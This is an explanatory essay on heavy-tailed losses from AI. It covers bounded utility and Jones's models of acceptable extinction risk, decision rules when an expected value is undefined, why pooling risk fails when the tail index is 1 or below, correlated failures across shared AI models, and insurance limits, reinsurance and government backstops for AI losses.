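If utility has both an upper and a lower limit, every gamble has a finite expected utility, whatever its tail index. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that without both limits, some gambles have infinite expected utility. Utility functions with constant relative risk aversion never have both. When η is above 1, utility has an upper limit but no lower one, which produces Weitzman's problem. When η is below 1, it has a lower limit but no upper one, so unlimited gains can make expected utility infinite. When η equals 1, it has neither limit.

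Bounded utility also limits how much extreme tails can affect a choice. Millner cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that if someone with bounded utility prefers one option to another, changing outcomes whose total probability is small enough can't reverse the preference. He infers that such outcomes don't affect policy choices, but that goes too far because "small enough" depends on the options and the bounds. For example, if ruin is a million times as bad as an ordinary bad year, a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin is as bad as ten such years.

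Bounds on individual utilities don't guarantee a bound on society's total utility either. Millner gives an example in which everyone's utility is bounded below, but a tiny minority is so averse to risk that the total is infinitely negative at some positive level of consumption.

The upper limit matters most for AI, since even a small chance of a growth explosion makes expected output infinite. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. He assumes that death has a utility of zero and that a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, roughly the U.S. figure.

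In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but creates a 1% risk of extinction each year, and society chooses when to stop.

| Risk aversion η | Years of AI growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no upper limit) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead, society should not start under any of the three values of η. The choices of η and risk each change the policy completely, and Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

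Jones then considers a singularity that brings infinite consumption immediately but carries a one-time risk of extinction. With η of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. With η = 2, the largest acceptable risk is 7.1%. On a scale where today's average utility is 6, the upper limit is 7, so infinite consumption can add only one unit. With growth of 2% a year and a combined discount and death rate of 2%, ordinary progress would provide half of that unit. The singularity therefore adds only the other half, which is 1/14 of the upper limit, or about 7.1%.

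The acceptable risk rises again if AI also extends lives, because the upper limit on utility from consumption doesn't apply to utility from longer lives. With η = 2, the acceptable risk is 30% if AI halves the death rate. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower every estimate of acceptable risk.

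Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of output per person. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He also drew the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs at random from wide ranges. In most draws, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP, and the average was above 8%, with no value placed on future generations.

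None of these results depends on a heavy tail. Both of Jones's papers treat extinction as a single finite loss, so the best amount to spend depends on the probability of extinction and on whether spending reduces it. If the risk is low and spending is ineffective, the best amount is zero. Bounded utility makes the calculation possible but doesn't determine the probability or the effectiveness of spending.

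### Choosing when no expected value exists

Some people can't accept an upper limit on utility because they think saving twice as many lives is always twice as good, however many lives are at stake. For them, options can still lack an expected value, and philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to choose between such options.

The following invented case tests four of them. A government must decide whether to require safety tests before developers release a new AI agent. The tests cost $1 billion, and without them there is a 1% chance that the agent causes an extra loss of $200 billion. On these figures alone, the expected cost is $1 billion with tests and $2 billion without.

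The total also includes everything else AI does that year. Suppose the net value of these other effects follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with an even chance of lying between a $50 billion loss and a $50 billion gain. A Cauchy distribution has a tail index of 1 on both sides, so its mean is undefined. The expected value of either policy is therefore undefined too.

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described the Pasadena game in 2004. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which adds up to about 0.69. But adding the same terms in a different order, with two gains and then one loss, gives about 1.04, and the terms can be reordered to give any total. No order is the correct one, so the game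 has no expected value.

Kenny Easwaran replied in 2008 that the game has a "weak" expectation of 0.69. As the number of plays grows, the average payoff becomes more and more likely to be close to 0.69, so a player who paid 60 cents a game for a large enough fixed number of games would almost certainly come out ahead.

This doesn't settle the government's choice, because the average of many Cauchy draws is as variable as one draw. If the background were symmetric with a slightly thinner tail, so that its exceedance probability fell as 1/(x ln x), it would still have no mean, but its weak expectation would be zero, and testing would be better by $1 billion.

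Mark Colyvan proposed a related method in 2008 that compares the options outcome by outcome. The background is the same under both policies, so it cancels, and testing is again better by $1 billion, even with the Cauchy tail. The background no longer cancels if testing changes it, for example by altering which AI systems companies build next.

The main objection to weak expectations is that they describe long runs, whereas a government makes this decision once or a few times. Even over an endless run, the average payoff of a gamble with only a weak expectation keeps making arbitrarily large swings, though they become rarer.

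Stochastic dominance doesn't use an average, so it can rank some options even when their expected losses are infinite. One option dominates another if it is no more likely to produce a loss above any threshold, and less likely to do so for at least one threshold. For example, if two Pareto losses have the same minimum and tail indices of 0.9 and 0.95, the second dominates because it is less likely to exceed every threshold above the minimum.

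Without a background, neither policy dominates, because skipping the tests gives a 99% chance of losing nothing. Christian Tarsney showed in *Exceeding Expectations* that this can change if the background is heavy-tailed and wide enough. A certain loss of $1 billion and a rare loss of $200 billion then each shift a broad curve only slightly, and only the average size of the shift matters. In the government's case, testing dominates once the background has a 50% chance of being more than about $120 billion from its center. At the $50 billion assumed here, it doesn't quite dominate.

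The rule gives the least guidance on the rarest catastrophes. If skipping the tests instead carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $200 trillion loss, the expected cost would still be $2 billion, but the background uncertainty would have to be a thousand times wider for the rule to settle the choice. That is about $120 trillion in either direction, roughly the world's annual output. Tarsney considers this limit an advantage because it lets people turn down gambles on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, but someone deciding about extinction risk may want more guidance.

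Under **quantile maximisation**, the decision-maker picks a quantile and chooses the option with the highest value at that quantile. Quantiles always exist, so the rule always gives an answer.

| Quantile of the total loss | With tests | Without tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.0bn | $0.7bn |
| 75% | $51.0bn | $52.1bn |
| 99% | $1,592.0bn | $1,593.3bn |

A government that used the median would skip the tests, and one that used the 75% or 99% quantile would require them. The rule gives no reason to prefer one quantile to another. For a company's reserve, a ratio of costs determines the quantile, but a choice between policies has no such ratio. The rule's result also may not depend on how severe the outcome is. Without the background, a government that used the 95% quantile would skip the tests whether the 1% chance was of losing $200 billion or of human extinction.

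**Ignoring tiny probabilities.** In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy 56-year-old man had about that chance of dying within a day and did not worry about it. In the government's choice, this rule removes the outermost parts of the background on both sides, and the rest has a mean of zero. The 1% risk is above the threshold, so the government should require the tests.

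The answer depends on how the government describes the risk. If the 1% consists of 200 separate ways for the agent to fail, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, then ignoring each one removes the whole risk and the tests look like a waste of $1 billion. Defenders of the rule can avoid this by ignoring only the worst outcomes whose combined probability is below the threshold. The result still depends heavily on the threshold. For cyber losses with a minimum of $1 million and α = 0.7, ignoring the worst 1 in 10,000 gives a mean of about $119 million, and ignoring the worst 1 in a million gives about $868 million.

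Small risks also accumulate across decisions. A government that ignored an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster in each of 10,000 decisions would have about a 39% chance of at least one disaster.

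## Diversification, insurance and limits on loss

Spreading risk over many independent cases is the standard protection against a disaster in any one of them. Its effectiveness depends on the tail index α, and when α is below 1, spreading increases the risk of large losses. Where spreading is unreliable, a contract, a budget or a reversible decision can still cap the loss.

### Averaging heavy-tailed losses

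Suppose n companies agree to share their losses equally, so that each pays the average. Their losses are independent, and each exceeds a large value x with probability C · x^(−α). For the average to exceed a large threshold t, the total must exceed nt. With a heavy tail, a total that large almost always comes from one huge loss, so its probability is about n times the chance that one given loss exceeds nt:

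P(average > t) ≈ n · C · (nt)^(−α) = n^(1−α) · P(X > t).

When n companies share losses equally, each helps pay for disasters at all n, but a disaster has to be n times as large to cost it the same amount. Sharing therefore makes a large loss less likely for each company if α is above 1 and more likely if α is below 1. With 100 companies, the chance falls to a tenth at α = 1.5, stays the same at α = 1 and rises to about 2.5 times its original level at α = 0.8.

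The formula applies to thresholds far above the mean. In the running example with α = 1.5, sharing losses among 100 companies cuts each company's chance of paying more than $100 million from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,600. But the chance of paying more than $10 million falls only to about a sixth of its original value, because ordinary losses already bring the average to about $3 million.

### When sharing makes everyone worse off

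Researchers in extreme value theory had long known that averaging losses raises the chance of very large ones when the mean is infinite. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that it raises the chance of exceeding any given threshold above the minimum loss. Their theorem covers any weighted average of Pareto losses with α of 1 or below, provided the losses have the same distribution and are either independent or negatively dependent. Negative dependence roughly means that a small loss for one company makes small losses for the others less likely.

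The simplest case is two independent losses with a minimum of $1 million and α = 1. A company that bears its own loss has a 10% chance of paying more than $10 million. If two companies split their losses equally, each pays more than $10 million whenever either loss exceeds $19 million, since the other is at least $1 million. That happens with probability 1 − (18/19)², or 10.2%. Including cases in which both losses are moderately large, each company's chance of paying more than $10 million rises to 11.5%.

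The theorem also covers losses that usually don't happen, such as earthquake damage, whether one event or several separate events trigger them. Its conclusion never holds when the losses have a finite mean, except in the trivial case where all the losses are always equal.

Chen and colleagues point out that when the mean loss is infinite, a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility has an expected utility of minus infinity whether or not the losses are pooled, so the theorem can't help that person choose. The theorem does matter to anyone who uses quantiles. A bank or insurer that must hold enough capital to cover, say, its 99% quantile needs more capital after pooling such losses than before.

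Rustam Ibragimov had proved a related result in his 2005 dissertation, for stable laws with infinite mean that take only positive values. When the infinite-mean law is instead symmetric, so that gains are as likely as losses, averaging makes both large gains and large losses more likely. Ibragimov and Johan Walden later showed that this still happens when outcomes are truncated at a sufficiently high limit. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes extensions of the 2022 theorem to losses whose distributions differ.

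Ibragimov and Walden's result about limits matters because real losses have a ceiling. A ceiling removes the penalty for sharing losses only at thresholds too high for a single loss to push the average past. If 100 companies share losses with α = 0.8 and no loss can exceed $1 trillion, the penalty applies at thresholds up to nearly $10 billion. If the ceiling is $50 million, one company's disaster adds at most $0.5 million to the average, and sharing helps at any threshold well above the mean.

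### Shared models and common failures

The formula n^(1−α) assumes that companies' losses are independent, which isn't true of companies that use the same AI model. If one fault causes the same loss at all 100 companies, the average equals each company's own loss, so sharing the losses leaves each company's loss unchanged.

A mixture of separate and shared faults is more realistic. Suppose 5% of each company's large losses come from a fault that hits all 100 companies equally, and the rest are independent. The 5% is invented. The chance of a large average loss, as a multiple of one company's own chance, is then 0.05 + 0.95 · 100^(1−α).

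| Tail index α | All losses independent | 5% from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The shared fault raises the chance of a large average loss most when the tail is thin. At α = 2.5 it makes such a loss 51 times as likely, because independent losses would almost never produce one. At α = 1.5 it raises the chance by about 45%. As long as α is above 1, the chance never falls below 5% of a single company's, however many companies join. When α is below 1, the shared fault makes a large average loss less likely, and *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) notes that for such losses perfect dependence is less risky than independence.

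Capital depends on quantiles. *Robust bounds in multivariate extremes* (2016) shows that far out in the tail, the quantile of a portfolio of dependent heavy-tailed risks is a constant multiple of a single risk's quantile. Here the constant is the figure in the table raised to the power 1/α. At α = 2.5, the shared fault raises the constant from 6% to 30%, so a pool whose capital was set by assuming independence would hold about a fifth of what it needs.

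Using several AI suppliers does not guarantee that their failures will be independent. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports on a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration, where many organisations depend on one provider, model or data centre, from correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision rules. An insurer can find concentration by asking customers which provider they use, but correlation may show up only as a pattern in claims or lawsuits. The study's example of a shared dependency, a faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, did not involve AI.

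The risk of natural catastrophes is easier to spread than the risk of AI failures, since one storm can't hit Florida and Japan on the same day. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that faults in widely used models aren't limited by place and time in this way, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Trout and colleagues make a similar comparison with staff. Attackers can deceive employees too, but employees' minds can't all be updated at once, as AI models can.

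### What insurers must hold

An insurer charges premiums to cover expected losses and holds capital for worse years. Suppose it insures all 1,000 incidents a year in the running example without limit, and must hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200.

With α = 2.5, expected losses are $1.67 billion and the insurer needs roughly $160 million of capital, or about 10 cents per dollar of expected loss. With the heavier tail of α = 1.5, expected losses are $3 billion and it needs about $3.4 billion, or $1.14 per dollar. Almost all of that capital is for one incident, since the year's largest loss has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding $3.4 billion. If investors want a 10% return, the cost of capital adds 11 cents to the premium per dollar of expected loss when α = 1.5, compared with 1 cent when α = 2.5.

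When α is between 1 and 2 and losses don't share a cause, diversification still works, but slowly. At α = 1.5, an insurer needs eight times as much business to halve its capital per dollar of expected loss, so small insurers may not be able to afford the capital. Trout and colleagues warn that with heavy enough tails diversification "breaks down entirely", because each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. That is right when α is 1 or below, or when losses share a cause.

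### Pricing with little data

The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September 2026, 36 of them Zurich executives. They sort AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The first zone contains limited, understandable losses that existing policies can in principle cover, and the fourth contains systemic risks whose size and causes nobody can determine in advance. The zones are conceptual and have no failure probabilities, so an underwriter can't calculate a premium from them (Netzwoche, *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken*, 2026).

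The study lists rising premiums, lower limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Trout and colleagues report that many insurers are excluding AI risks from existing policies. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. In October, Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, called AI liability "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date" (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). He expects a combination of clearer wording, exclusions and separate AI policies.

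Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Swift (2026) reports in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* that a few large AI losses will probably fall on these existing policies first.

More than 90% of businesses surveyed by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, said they needed cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But the most interested firms were heavy users of generative AI and those that had already had serious incidents. If these firms are also the most likely to claim, a premium based on the average firm would be too low.

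Trout and colleagues propose pricing insurance for AI agents based on technical tests and how much a company uses the agents, because data on past losses go out of date quickly. They cite nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters with little data, and say that insurers were pricing nuclear risk remarkably accurately by the 1970s. The precedent is encouraging, but nuclear reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do. Technical tests also reveal little about how large the worst losses could be.

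### A $50 million policy limit

Most policies have a limit, the most that the insurer will pay. If the limit is L million dollars and the minimum loss is $1 million, the insurer's expected payment per incident is

1 + (1 − L^(1−α)) / (α − 1),

and the expected loss above the limit is L^(1−α)/(α − 1). With a $50 million limit and α = 1.5, the insurer expects to pay $2.72 million of the $3 million, and the remaining $0.28 million, or 9.4%, is uninsured. With α = 2.5, the insurer pays all but about $1,900 of the $1.67 million, so only 0.1% is uninsured.

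The uninsured loss behind these averages is concentrated in a few incidents. With α = 1.5, one incident in 354 exceeds the limit, and the company's uninsured loss in those incidents averages $100 million. With α = 2.5, one incident in 17,700 exceeds the limit, and the uninsured loss averages $33 million.

The limit reduces the capital the insurer needs. For 1,000 independent incidents at α = 1.5, the capital falls from $3.4 billion to about $370 million, or 14 cents per dollar of expected payments. The limit also makes the insurer's price much less sensitive to α. If the insurer knows only that α is between 1.2 and 1.8, its expected payment per incident falls from $3.7 million to $2.2 million as α rises across that range, a factor of 1.7. The expected loss above the limit falls from $2.3 million to $55,000, a factor of about 42.

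An insurer can also sell a higher limit and pay a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, to cover the upper part. The table shows each company's expected loss per incident if the insurer covers the first $50 million and the reinsurer covers the next $450 million.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | α = 1.5 | α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $50m | Insurer | $2.72m | $1.66m |
| $50m to $500m | Reinsurer | $193,000 | $1,800 |
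| Above $500m | The company, its victims or the state | $89,000 | $60 |

Prices under the two tail indices differ by a factor of 1.6 for the first layer, 106 for the second and 1,500 for the third. Each party limits its own loss by passing on a part that is harder to price. If a reinsurer charges for α = 1.5 and the tail turns out to be thin, its customers pay about a hundred times their expected claims.

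For the cyber losses described earlier, with α = 0.7 and a ceiling of $1 trillion, the mean loss was about $186 million. A $50 million policy would cover about $8.4 million of that mean, or about 5%. The policy limit still makes the insurer's share easy to price, but the company keeps the other 95% of the expected loss.

### Exclusions and public backstops

A limit on each policy does not prevent a very large total loss when one failure affects many policies. If a faulty model caused a full $50 million claim on each of 1,000 policies, the insurer would owe $50 billion. If it had set its premiums and capital for independent losses, it would have about $3.1 billion to pay those claims.

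Insurers can limit their losses from a single cause by capping what they pay for all claims arising from it, or by excluding those claims. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying AI models. They add that an insurer can enforce this exclusion only if technical logs show where the fault arose. Such exclusions make the remaining losses close to independent, as pooling requires, but customers lose cover for the failure they can do least to prevent.

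Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. For larger losses, they suggest additional sources of money. AI developers could form a mutual, a member-owned fund that pays its members' losses, as nuclear operators did after the Three Mile Island accident. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose value if a specified disaster happens. A government backstop would pay losses above some level, as public schemes for terrorism already do.

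The case for agreeing on a backstop beforehand comes from the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover. This froze large construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce US output by several trillion dollars over five years, partly through a similar withdrawal of cover. This is a worst-case estimate that depends on how investors and regulators would react.

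A government backstop transfers extreme losses to taxpayers but does not make them less likely. It may make them more likely if companies take less care when someone else pays, so companies need to bear a meaningful share of the loss. No payment could compensate for human extinction, and according to the Zurich study, insurance cannot replace risk reduction or absorb every systemic loss.

### Many small bets on a heavy upper tail

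Heavy tails can also benefit investors. An investor in a new company can lose only the stake, while the gain has no fixed limit. Chen and colleagues note that their theorem reverses for gains. If payoffs are Pareto with α of 1 or below, anyone who prefers more money to less should spread a fixed sum over many projects instead of backing one. This assumes that a smaller stake earns a proportionally smaller payoff, as shares in a company do. The result still holds if the projects are rivals in an innovation race, where one project's success makes the others less likely to succeed. It does not cover projects that all depend on the same AI model and succeed or fail together.

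When the tail index α is above 1, spreading a budget across more projects makes the return steadier, but it doesn't make a losing programme profitable. Suppose a research funder pays for 100 projects at $1 million each. One in ten succeeds, and the value of a success follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $5 million. With α = 1.5, the average success is worth $15 million and the programme makes an average profit of $50 million. With α = 2.5, the average success is worth $8.3 million and the programme loses $17 million on average. It breaks even on average at α = 2. The funder can lose at most $100 million whatever α is, but whether the programme is worth funding depends on α.

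Results from one round are a poor guide to whether a programme is good, because at α = 1.5 even a good programme usually looks disappointing until a rare success makes up for the rest.

Funders sometimes give up the largest gains unintentionally. If the funder licenses each success for payments capped at $50 million, it loses 21% of the value when α = 1.5, and the programme's expected gain falls from $50 million to $18 million. When α = 2.5, the same licence loses about 1% of the value. An investor who expects a heavy upper tail should therefore limit how much it stakes without capping its gains.

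### Caps, stages and reversible decisions

The funder can also commit in stages. Suppose it first spends $0.2 million on each project, then reviews them all. The review drops 45 of the 90 projects that would fail and one of the ten that would succeed. The other 54 projects each get their remaining $0.8 million, so the programme costs about $63 million instead of $100 million.

| Plan | Expected gain, α = 1.5 | Expected gain, α = 2.5 |
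|---|---|---|
| Fund every project in full | $50m | −$17m |
| Fund in full, payments capped at $50m | $18m | −$18m |
| Fund in stages | $72m | $12m |

Staging does best in both columns, but the advantage disappears if the tail is heavier still. At α = 1.1 the average success is worth $55 million, so wrongly dropping one costs more than the $37 million the review saves. The funder only needs to know roughly how close α is to 1. The closer it is, the more cautious the funder should be about dropping projects, especially if reviewers tend to reject unusual ideas that have the largest possible payoffs.

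Companies can also release AI systems in stages, starting with a small group of users. If the possible harm grows with the number of users, the maximum loss is lower in the first stage. But a first stage without very large losses is weak evidence about the tail. In the running example, 100 incidents without a loss above $100 million favour α = 2.5 over α = 1.5 by a factor of only 1.1. Staged release still helps companies find common faults, but they should keep limiting what the system can do as they add users.

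Companies can pay to keep their use of AI reversible. The Zurich study recommends that they test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to another system or continue critical work during a disruption. Suppose a group of companies with 1,000 incidents a year could cap every loss at $50 million with a fallback costing $20 million a year. The fallback would prevent about $283 million in losses a year at α = 1.5 and $1.9 million at α = 2.5. The break-even point happens to be α = 2, as it was for the research programme. When α is 1 or below, the fallback is worth far more than it costs unless the largest possible loss is very low.

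| Measure | Is an estimate of α needed? | Cost if α is really 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on exposure | Not to set the cap, but to judge whether the bets pay | $17m on a $100m research programme |
| Staged commitment | Roughly, to decide how readily to drop projects | None in the example, since staging still gains $12m |
| Reversible decision | Roughly, to decide how much to pay for the fallback | $18m a year |

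Keeping the tail thin has modest costs in these examples because the caps, reviews and fallbacks have known prices. More would be lost if a cap stopped a company from using a beneficial system, or if a review delayed a useful drug by a year.

Reversibility also depends on speed. A company can switch off a customer-service agent that gives wrong advice and prevent most further losses, but it can't retrieve stolen data or recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Losses of that kind have to be capped beforehand.
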